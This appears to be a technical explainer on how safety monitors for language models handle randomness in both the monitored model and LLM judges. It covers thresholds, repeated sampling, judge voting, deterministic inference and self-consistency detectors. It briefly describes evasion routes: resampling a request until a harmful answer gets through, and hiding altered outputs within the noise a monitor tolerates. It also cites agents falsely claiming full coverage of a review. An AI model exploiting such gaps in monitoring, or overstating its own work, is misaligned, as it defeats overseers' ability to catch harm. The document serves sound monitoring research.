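# Making safety monitors decide reliably when the monitored model is stochastic

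## Why one sample is not enough for a verdict

A safety monitor checks a language model's output while the model is in use and decides whether to raise an alarm. An alarm may stop the answer, send it to a stronger check or call in a human reviewer. Commercial products already use such monitors. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, running on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its answers during generation. When a classifier declines a request, the customer gets a refusal.

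A language model can answer the same input differently each time. A monitor that reads only one answer might have reached the opposite verdict if it had read another. Many monitors are themselves language models, so their verdicts on the same answer can vary too.

### How a language model picks each token

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that OpenAI's *Advanced usage* puts at roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. To choose the next token, the model first computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier continuation of the text so far. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

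pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 100%.

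The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe two common methods in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The first lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point and takes the token whose segment contains it. In the example at temperature 1, the point 0.60 selects the first token and the point 0.70 the second. The second method, the Gumbel-max trick, adds a random amount to the logarithm of each probability and takes the token with the highest total. Each token keeps its original probability of being chosen. Both methods use a pseudorandom generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same probabilities and seed give the same token.

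Each new token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next logits, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer. For example, an answer to a dangerous request will probably be a refusal if it opens with "Sorry" but probably not if it opens with "Sure". Small amounts of randomness also add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a 95% chance of being drawn at each of 200 positions, the chance of drawing it every time is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The model therefore has a probability distribution over whole answers to any given input, and each run draws one answer from it.

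Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero may not make a model repeat its output, because differences in hardware and software can shift the probabilities slightly. Customers of the large AI companies also have little control over sampling. OpenAI labels the seed setting "deprecated" in its developer reference page *Create chat completion* and promises only a best effort at repeating a result. Anthropic returns an error when a customer sets a non-default temperature on several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. A monitor for such a model therefore has to work even though the model's outputs vary.

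### The monitor as a statistical test

A monitor reduces one or more outputs to a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. This is a hypothesis test whose default assumption is that nothing is wrong. The score varies even when nothing is wrong, and the distribution of these scores is called the null distribution. The monitor should raise an alarm only when the score is higher than the null distribution would ordinarily give.

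The monitor's false alarm rate is the share of safe cases on which it raises an alarm. Its missed detection rate is the share of unsafe cases on which it raises none, and its power is one minus that rate.

This invented example shows how the two errors depend on the threshold. Suppose a monitor scores each output from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more dangerous content. Ten safe outputs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. Five unsafe outputs score 0.35, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95.

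| Threshold | False alarms among 10 safe outputs | False alarm rate per output | Missed among 5 unsafe outputs | Missed detection rate per output | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 30% | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.65 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 60% | 40% |

No threshold separates all the safe scores from the unsafe ones, because the highest safe score is above three of the unsafe scores. Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.80 removes all five false alarms but also loses three of the five detections. Which row is best depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed detection.

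To reduce both errors at once, the operator needs a better score. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tried two scores on the same task, which was to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems by the small model Mistral-7B. The first came from a separate model that specialises in checking reasoning steps. The second used the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave to its own tokens, which cost almost nothing to obtain. With the monitors set to tolerate false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the specialist's score gave a power above 90%, and the model's own probabilities gave around 50%. (Their scores measure safety rather than danger, so the alarm goes off when the score falls below the threshold. The reasoning is otherwise the same.)

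A false alarm rate also means little unless we know whether it is measured per step or per solution. Schirmer and colleagues count whole sequences, so a correct solution is a false alarm if any of its steps sets off the monitor. If the steps were independent, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per step would raise an alarm in 64% of correct twenty-step solutions.

### Three sources of chance

The table treats each score as fixed, but some scores would change on a second run. The threshold also came from a limited set of examples.

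The monitored model samples its answers, so the same prompt can get a different answer each time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 runs per prompt across four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full answers. A monitor that raises an alarm on full compliance would have done so in only eight of the 20 runs. Temperature changes explain part of this variation, but for some prompts the label also changed between seeds at a single temperature.

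Whether this variation counts as an error depends on what the monitor has to decide. If it only has to decide whether the current answer is harmful, it is right not to flag a refusal, whatever else the model might have said. But operators often have broader questions, such as whether the model is safe to deploy, whether it still behaves as it did last week, or whether an account is looking for dangerous material. A single refusal is weak evidence for answering these, because the same prompt might have produced full instructions on the next run.

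A monitor that is also a language model adds its own noise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a Claude Opus 4.8 judge to classify 774 runs in which an AI agent had left part of a review undone. The judge had to decide whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it or claimed to have covered everything. It classified each run eight times from the same input, and in 69 of the 774 cases the eight verdicts did not all agree. In 43 of those, the verdicts differed on whether the agent had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, so running the judge once could have given either result.

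That judge was steady on the large majority of cases. Verdicts on close comparisons can be much less steady. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found one question on which GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict appeared in only 22 of 50 runs, although some of that variation may come from Yagubyan shuffling the order of the two answers. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee consistent verdicts either. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge at temperature zero gave mixed verdicts on 10 of 50 items over ten runs.

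A small variation in the score changes the verdict only when the score is near the threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge model named Jev estimated the probability that an answer met a grading criterion, with 0.5 as the threshold between the two verdicts. Over five passes, verdicts changed only for items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the threshold. Repeating the check is therefore most useful for borderline scores and mostly wasted on scores far from the threshold.

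The verdict also depends on chance through the calibration set, the cases the operator sets aside to choose the threshold. Suppose the operator places the threshold just above the highest safe score. With the ten safe outputs from the table, the threshold is just above 0.75, and the unsafe output with a score of 0.70 passes without an alarm. If the calibration set had not included the safe output at 0.75, the threshold would be just above 0.60, and the same unsafe output would set off the alarm, even though the monitored model and the monitor were unchanged.

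If a threshold has a true false alarm rate of 10% per output, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten independent safe outputs will raise no alarms. An operator who sets the threshold just above the highest of ten safe scores therefore runs a 35% risk that the true rate exceeds 10%. With 50 safe scores, the risk is about 0.5%. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that an operator can make. The weaker guarantee keeps the false alarm rate below a target on average over all possible calibration sets. The stronger one keeps it below the target for all but a small, chosen fraction of those sets, which requires a more conservative threshold and usually more calibration data.

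These sources are easy to confuse, and each has a different remedy. Larsen found 81 prompts for which the label on the answers of one model, Qwen 2.5, changed between seeds at temperature zero, and at least nine of those changes came from the judge alone. If the two kinds of sampling noise are independent, and a monitor averages its score over m outputs with k readings of each, the variance of the average is

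V₁ / m + V₂ / (m × k)

where V₁ is the variance between outputs and V₂ is the variance between readings of the same output. Reading one output a hundred times shrinks only the second term, and V₁ remains in full. Drawing more outputs shrinks both. A badly placed threshold stays where it is in either case, and only more or better calibration data will move it.

### What a monitor can compare

The simplest monitor compares an output's score with a threshold. Schirmer and colleagues did this by running Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on each turn of a conversation. A self-consistency check samples the same model several times and scores how much the answers agree. A monitor can also compare samples from the deployed model with samples from a trusted copy, called the reference model, and test whether both sets come from the same distribution. Seeded replay recomputes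 an output on a trusted copy with the same random seed and measures how much the two outputs differ. Replay can check an individual output, but as Rinberg and colleagues point out, comparing distributions cannot. All of these methods need a threshold, because correct systems also produce some disagreement.

Sampling a model more times makes unsafe behavior easier to catch, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose a model fully complies with a dangerous request in 40% of runs, as in Larsen's example, and that the runs are independent. A single run will miss the problem 60% of the time, while five runs will all miss it only 8% of the time. But if the monitor has a 10% false alarm rate per output and flags an input when any of five outputs reaches the threshold, it will flag 41% of safe inputs. A user who wants the dangerous answer can send the request five times and have a 92% chance of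 getting it at least once.

An operator therefore has to decide where to set the threshold with a limited number of examples, and how to keep false alarms manageable when the monitor checks many steps and many users, most of whom do nothing harmful. The operator also has to work out what an attacker could gain from the noise, either by retrying until a random sample goes their way or by hiding a harmful change within the variation that the monitor allows.

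## Measuring the noise and removing what can be removed

Before setting a threshold, an operator can run the unchanged system repeatedly on a fixed set of inputs to measure how often the monitor's verdicts change by chance. Done carefully, this also shows how much of the noise comes from the monitored model and how much from the judge, the language model that reads its answers. The operator can then reduce the noise from the judge.

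### Running the same inputs again

The inputs should resemble real traffic, with some unsafe and borderline cases added. The system processes each input n times with the same model version, instructions and sampling settings, and the operator saves every answer with its verdict. If k of the n runs raise an alarm, the estimated alarm probability for that input is p = k/n. This estimate is rough when n is small, so the operator should report an interval with it. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which still works when p is 0 or 1:

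(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), eight alarms in 20 runs give an interval of 22% to 61% for the alarm probability, and 40 alarms in 100 runs narrow it to between 31% and 50%. An input that raises no alarm in 20 runs could still have an alarm probability as high as 16%. After 100 runs without an alarm, the upper limit is about 4%.

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose verdict changes across repeated runs of the same check. It depends heavily on the number of runs, so it means little unless that number is reported too. If an input has a 5% chance of raising an alarm on each run, two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time, but 20 runs will include both verdicts 64% of the time. Some authors define the term differently. Yagubyan uses it for the share of runs that go against the most common verdict.

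The operator measures the judge's flip rate by having it read each saved answer several times. Because the answer stays the same, any change in the verdict must come from the judge. To measure the model's flip rate, the operator takes the judge's most common verdict on each answer and compares these verdicts across answers to the same input. If the operator used a single verdict per answer instead, the judge's noise would count as the model's.

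Larsen separated the judge's noise from the model's by finding prompts for which a model had produced identical text with all five seeds at temperature zero. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to the identical answers for one of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 and nine of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Because the same judge was much noisier on Qwen's answers than on Llama's, an operator should measure a judge on answers from the model it will monitor.

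### How much the monitored model varies

In Larsen's latest figures, the label changed at least once in 20 runs for 18% to 28% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model. Those runs mixed four temperatures, so they overstate the noise in a system with fixed settings. This table shows the share of prompts whose label changed across five seeds at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
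|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These figures include the judge's noise and count changes among all three of Larsen's labels. A monitor with only two verdicts would flip less often. Over all 20 runs, the average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

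The instability was concentrated in requests where the right answer is unclear. Larsen called a prompt unstable if its most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. By that standard, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. An overall flip rate depends on the mix of inputs, so an operator should also report it by category.

Larsen ran each prompt five times at each temperature, which is too few to find rare failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed a method from electronics, where engineers stress a component to make hidden faults appear sooner. Broadwater stressed the models by repeating prompts, sometimes at a higher temperature. Four models received about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, first three times each at temperature zero,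 as an ordinary benchmark might, and then 100 times each. For every model, fewer prompts passed all 100 runs than passed all three, as we would expect from rare failures. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three runs, but only a 13% chance of passing 100.

Broadwater found that the estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That may be enough for an average, but a failure that occurs 1% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 runs. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers can share server conditions and so may not be fully independent, which would make the intervals too narrow. Spreading the runs over different days and times would help.

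The comparison between models also depended on what counted as a failure. At temperature zero, Gemma 3N gave harmful answers in 5.4% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 1.3%. When Broadwater also counted other answers that should have been refusals, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS-20B to 7.8%. Operators should therefore define what should raise an alarm before comparing systems or versions of the same system.

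An average rate can stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at six temperatures. Their measure of decision instability reached 53% at temperature 1, even where the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. If a monitor's verdict changes from safe to unsafe on one prompt and from unsafe to safe on another, the average stays the same.

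### How much the judge varies

A judge's noise often comes from a setting left at its default. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, open-source safety evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs. With the temperature at zero, and even with the judge restricted to its single most likely token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Seven borderline items are not enough to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary traffic.

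Other studies also found that lowering the temperature reduces the noise but does not remove all of it. Yagubyan asked two judges to compare pairs of good answers. The share of verdicts that went against the judge's usual one fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at zero for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical mix. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. At temperature zero, most judges changed almost none of their verdicts between runs, but three changed 3.1% to 5.7%.

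Newer judges are not necessarily more consistent. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, used Kimi K3 as a judge to grade the same 100 replies four times at temperature zero. Kimi K3 rated 57 replies usable on the first pass, then 46, 49 and 52. Across the last three passes, 18 of the 100 replies got differing verdicts.

How much this noise matters depends on how the monitor uses the score. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a test in which a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for the same answer rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the answers equally well at every temperature. A noisy judge may therefore rank cases well enough for human review even if its individual scores are too unsteady to compare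 with a fixed threshold.

The simplest remedy is to set the judge's temperature to zero explicitly, but some models do not support this. The judge model Luna in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* runs only at temperature 1. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of zero.

Lowering the monitored model's temperature is different, because its variation is part of the behavior the monitor has to judge. A lower temperature is also not always safer. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B failed in about 8% of runs at temperature zero and only about 3% at 0.8. The operator should measure the system at the temperature it will use to answer users.

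### Why temperature zero does not make a model repeat itself

At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, but rounding can change the logits slightly between runs.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The result depends on the order of addition, a property called non-associativity. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token, so small differences can arise at many points.

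The order in which the server adds numbers changes mainly because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the server would give the same results if it received exactly the same batch again. But the batch depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can control.

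Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. The two continuations must have had nearly equal logits, so a rounding difference was enough to change the choice. If a refusal and a compliant answer are also nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the model gives.

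These differences can grow larger in long answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The number and type of graphics processors also affected the output, so verdicts may change when an operator moves the same model to new hardware.

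Expert routing can add to the problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which changes the result by much more than the rounding did. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that the serving software also chooses its settings for the experts' calculations by the number of tokens in the batch. All 18 settings they compared on Qwen3-30B-A3B gave identical results, so this choice does not always introduce noise, and only a test can show whether it does on a given system.

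Output variation differs widely between systems. Larsen found that at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 produced identical text with all five seeds for 73% of prompts, compared with only 18% for Qwen 2.5. Most textual differences do not change a verdict or an answer. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server running at temperature zero, the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Commercial services can vary more. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks with deterministic settings, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

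In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta propose measuring this leftover randomness with a single number, the background temperature. It is the temperature at which an ideal system, with no numerical noise, would vary as much as the real one does at temperature zero. An operator could use it to compare providers without access to their servers.

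### Making the arithmetic repeatable

An operator that runs the judge on its own servers can remove the effect of the batch by using batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on a graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

For matrix multiplication, the easiest way to keep batch size from affecting the results is to use one fixed configuration for every batch size. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because the software often has to divide a long text among several processor cores to work quickly. Ordinary software chooses the number of pieces to suit the load, while the batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece. With a size of 256 tokens, it always divides a 1,000-token text into three pieces of 256 and one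 of 232. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Making output repeatable slows inference. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds instead of 26, and an improved attention kernel cut this to 42. The slowdown can also affect users who do not need repeatable output. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required determinism forced a batch of 11 requests onto the slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56%.

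Recent systems make a model's output repeatable with much less slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the noise enters when the software switches between them. Their system, Detent, finds the few settings that depend on the batch and fixes them in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, whereas the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a system that instead fixes the shape of the batch, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in tests with batches of four. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to accept numerical noise in a judge that the operator hosts, though customers of a commercial service still depend on what the provider offers.

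Repeatable arithmetic also leaves less numerical noise in which an attacker could hide a changed output. But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong, and it may depend on arbitrary details. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in five of 20 cases. In such cases, an operator who ran a deterministic judge once with each wording would see two conflicting verdicts and no noise.

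### Voting over a judge's verdicts

If the operator cannot make the judge repeatable, it can run the judge several times on the same answer and take the majority verdict. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on an item with probability q, and the n votes are independent, where n is odd. The majority is wrong when more than half of the votes are wrong:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n

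Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n votes are wrong. The results for several error rates are:

| Chance that one vote is wrong | 5 votes | 11 votes | 21 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 45% | 41% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% | 97% |

Voting works well when the judge is usually right about an item. If the judge is wrong 45% of the time, more votes improve the verdict only slowly. At 50%, the verdict stays random however many votes the operator collects. At 70%, voting makes the verdict worse because it converges on the judge's usual answer, which is wrong.

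The error rate in this formula is for a single item, so using the judge's average error rate instead can be misleading. Suppose a judge's average error rate is 30%. If it has a 30% chance of error on every item, 21 votes will reduce its error rate to 3%. But if it is always wrong on 30% of the items and always right on the rest, its error rate will stay at 30% however many votes are taken. Rerunning the judge can distinguish these cases, since its verdicts would change often in the first case and never in the second.

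Real judges fall between these extremes. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. Reaching 90% agreement took three votes, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures measure how consistently a judge reaches its own usual verdict, not how often that verdict is right.

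Yagubyan suggests screening every item with five to ten runs and then using 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones, to concentrate votes on borderline items. The operator can also stop a vote once one side has enough votes to win, such as three matching verdicts in a five-vote check. If an item is still nearly evenly split after many votes, another vote is unlikely to help, and the operator would do better to send it to a human reviewer.

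The monitor's votes should all judge the same answer. A majority vote across different answers from the monitored model would hide the failures the monitor is meant to find. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 40% of its answers, the majority verdict would usually be "safe". Agreement among a model's answers can still be a useful signal, but it needs a different score.

Voting also does not correct the judge's systematic errors. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the beginning of an answer and asked the judge whether the original or the new version was safer. The harmful content was the same in both, so the right verdict was a tie. Most judges preferred the version with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo almost always did. Asking such a judge 21 times would only make the operator more confident in the wrong verdict.

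*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a similar result for essay grading. Nine of 12 judges were consistent enough to meet a common reliability standard with a single reading, and the other three needed only two. But their scores were biased in directions that differed between judges, and the paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

Using several different judges can help if their errors differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of models agreed with human raters more than single judges did and were less affected by misleading wording, although even the best panels were still affected by it. Judges on a panel may also disagree about what "safe" means. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess the same responses. On advice in regulated fields such as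 finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most responses unsafe on the grounds that such advice was unsuitable for a language model, while the other judges were far more lenient. A majority vote would overrule Haiku even if the operator agreed with it. The operator needs cases with trusted labels to find out which judges are right.

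## Comparing a model's samples with one another

A self-consistency check uses variation among the monitored model's answers to the same question as its signal, whereas a majority vote over a judge's verdicts averages variation out as noise. The answers should mostly agree if the model has learned the relevant fact and differ if it is guessing. The operator needs no list of correct answers and no access to the model's internals, so the method also works with commercial models that return only text.

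### From samples to a score

The operator draws K samples from the model for the same input and works out which ones mean the same thing. The operator then scores how much the samples disagree and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. The temperature has to be above zero, because at zero the samples would be nearly identical whether or not the model was guessing. Deciding which samples mean the same thing is the hardest part, since a model can word one answer in many ways.

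Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check one answer sentence by sentence against the others. They draw the main answer at temperature zero and 20 more samples at temperature 1. A second model then estimates how likely it is that each sample contradicts a given sentence, and the sentence's score is the average:

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ P(sentence i contradicts sample n)

N is the number of extra samples. The second model can be a natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to label whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In another version, a language model answers whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other answer as 0.5. If 5 of 20 samples support a claimed birth year and 15 do not, the sentence scores 0.75.

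Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole set of answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but the reverse is not true, so these answers go into different groups. The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. The score is the entropy of the groups:

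SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over all groups c

P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. An operator who can see the token probabilities can use them to estimate P(c). Otherwise, the share of samples in group c serves as the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two estimates worked about equally well.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is

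−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten agreeing samples give 0, and ten different answers give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would raise an alarm for the 6–3–1 split but not for a 9–1 split, which scores 0.33.

This score also varies by chance. If a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 35% of checks on that question, for a score of 0. In 26% of checks, at least two samples will give the rarer answer, which puts the score at 0.50 or higher and sets off the alarm.

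Grouping errors add to the noise. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The software put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human rater's and found pairwise agreement between about 0.8 and 0.9 for every method listed. An operator should read some of the groups before trusting the scores.

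### How well disagreement finds wrong answers

Most studies measure these detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The invented scores used earlier, for ten safe and five unsafe outputs, have an AUROC of 0.86 because the unsafe output scores higher in 43 of the 50 pairs. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not show how many errors a monitor will catch at a tolerable false alarm rate. With these scores, a threshold that allows no false alarms catches only 40% of the unsafe outputs.

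In a promising early test, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random scores would get 73%. The version that asked a language model reached 93.4%, the NLI version 92.5%, and the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities 87.5%. On the harder task of finding major errors in passages that were not wholly invented, the language-model version scored 53.2%, where random scores would get 29.7%. It reached 65.3% when it compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with other samples, so a trusted source is better than self-comparison where one exists.

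Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. The models were LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer.

In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tried a variant that needs only one extra answer. They asked GPT-3 each question again but made the new answer begin with a phrase such as "It must be". On one set of questions, 83% to 90% of the correct answers stayed the same, depending on the phrase, compared with 33% to 46% of the incorrect ones.

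Results on newer models are weaker. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with five samples per input for the methods that need them. This table shows the average AUROC for question answering:

| Detector | What it needs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several samples and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
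| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Several samples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | Internal states and labelled examples | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely an answer's tokens were according to the model that generated them. It matched or beat both sampling methods on all four models without extra samples. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, did better than perplexity. An operator who hosts the model should therefore try these signals before sampling repeatedly, but a customer who receives only text cannot use them.

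The results also depended heavily on the task. In mathematics, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.61 to 0.81, while semantic entropy scored 0.51 to 0.62. On summaries, semantic entropy was close to chance for all four models, at 0.52 to 0.56. One likely reason is that two summaries of the same article can both be accurate without entailing each other.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.790 from 2024, because Li and colleagues used fewer samples, different datasets and a different way of labelling answers as right or wrong. But Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found low scores in *BEACON*. They tested Mistral-7B on 7,617 questions from seven datasets and measured an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for a SelfCheckGPT-style check.

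Small models on personal devices gave mixed results. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two compressed models with 3 billion parameters, asking each model 200 trivia questions. Semantic entropy was the worst detector on Llama 3.2, with an AUROC of 0.69, and the best on Qwen2.5, with 0.89. A simple measure of how many words the samples shared scored 0.84 on Llama and 0.87 on Qwen. The models answered only 5 to 12 questions correctly, so these estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama ran from 0.50 to 0.86. The reversal in ranking could be chance, but the word-overlap result is a good reason to try that method first on short answers.

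### When the model gives the same wrong answer every time

The main objection to self-consistency checks is that agreement shows only that an answer is stable. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample and score 0, as it would if the answer were correct. A model that reliably gives dangerous instructions will also score 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They acknowledge that it does not address cases where training systematically leads a model to behave dangerously or mislead users.

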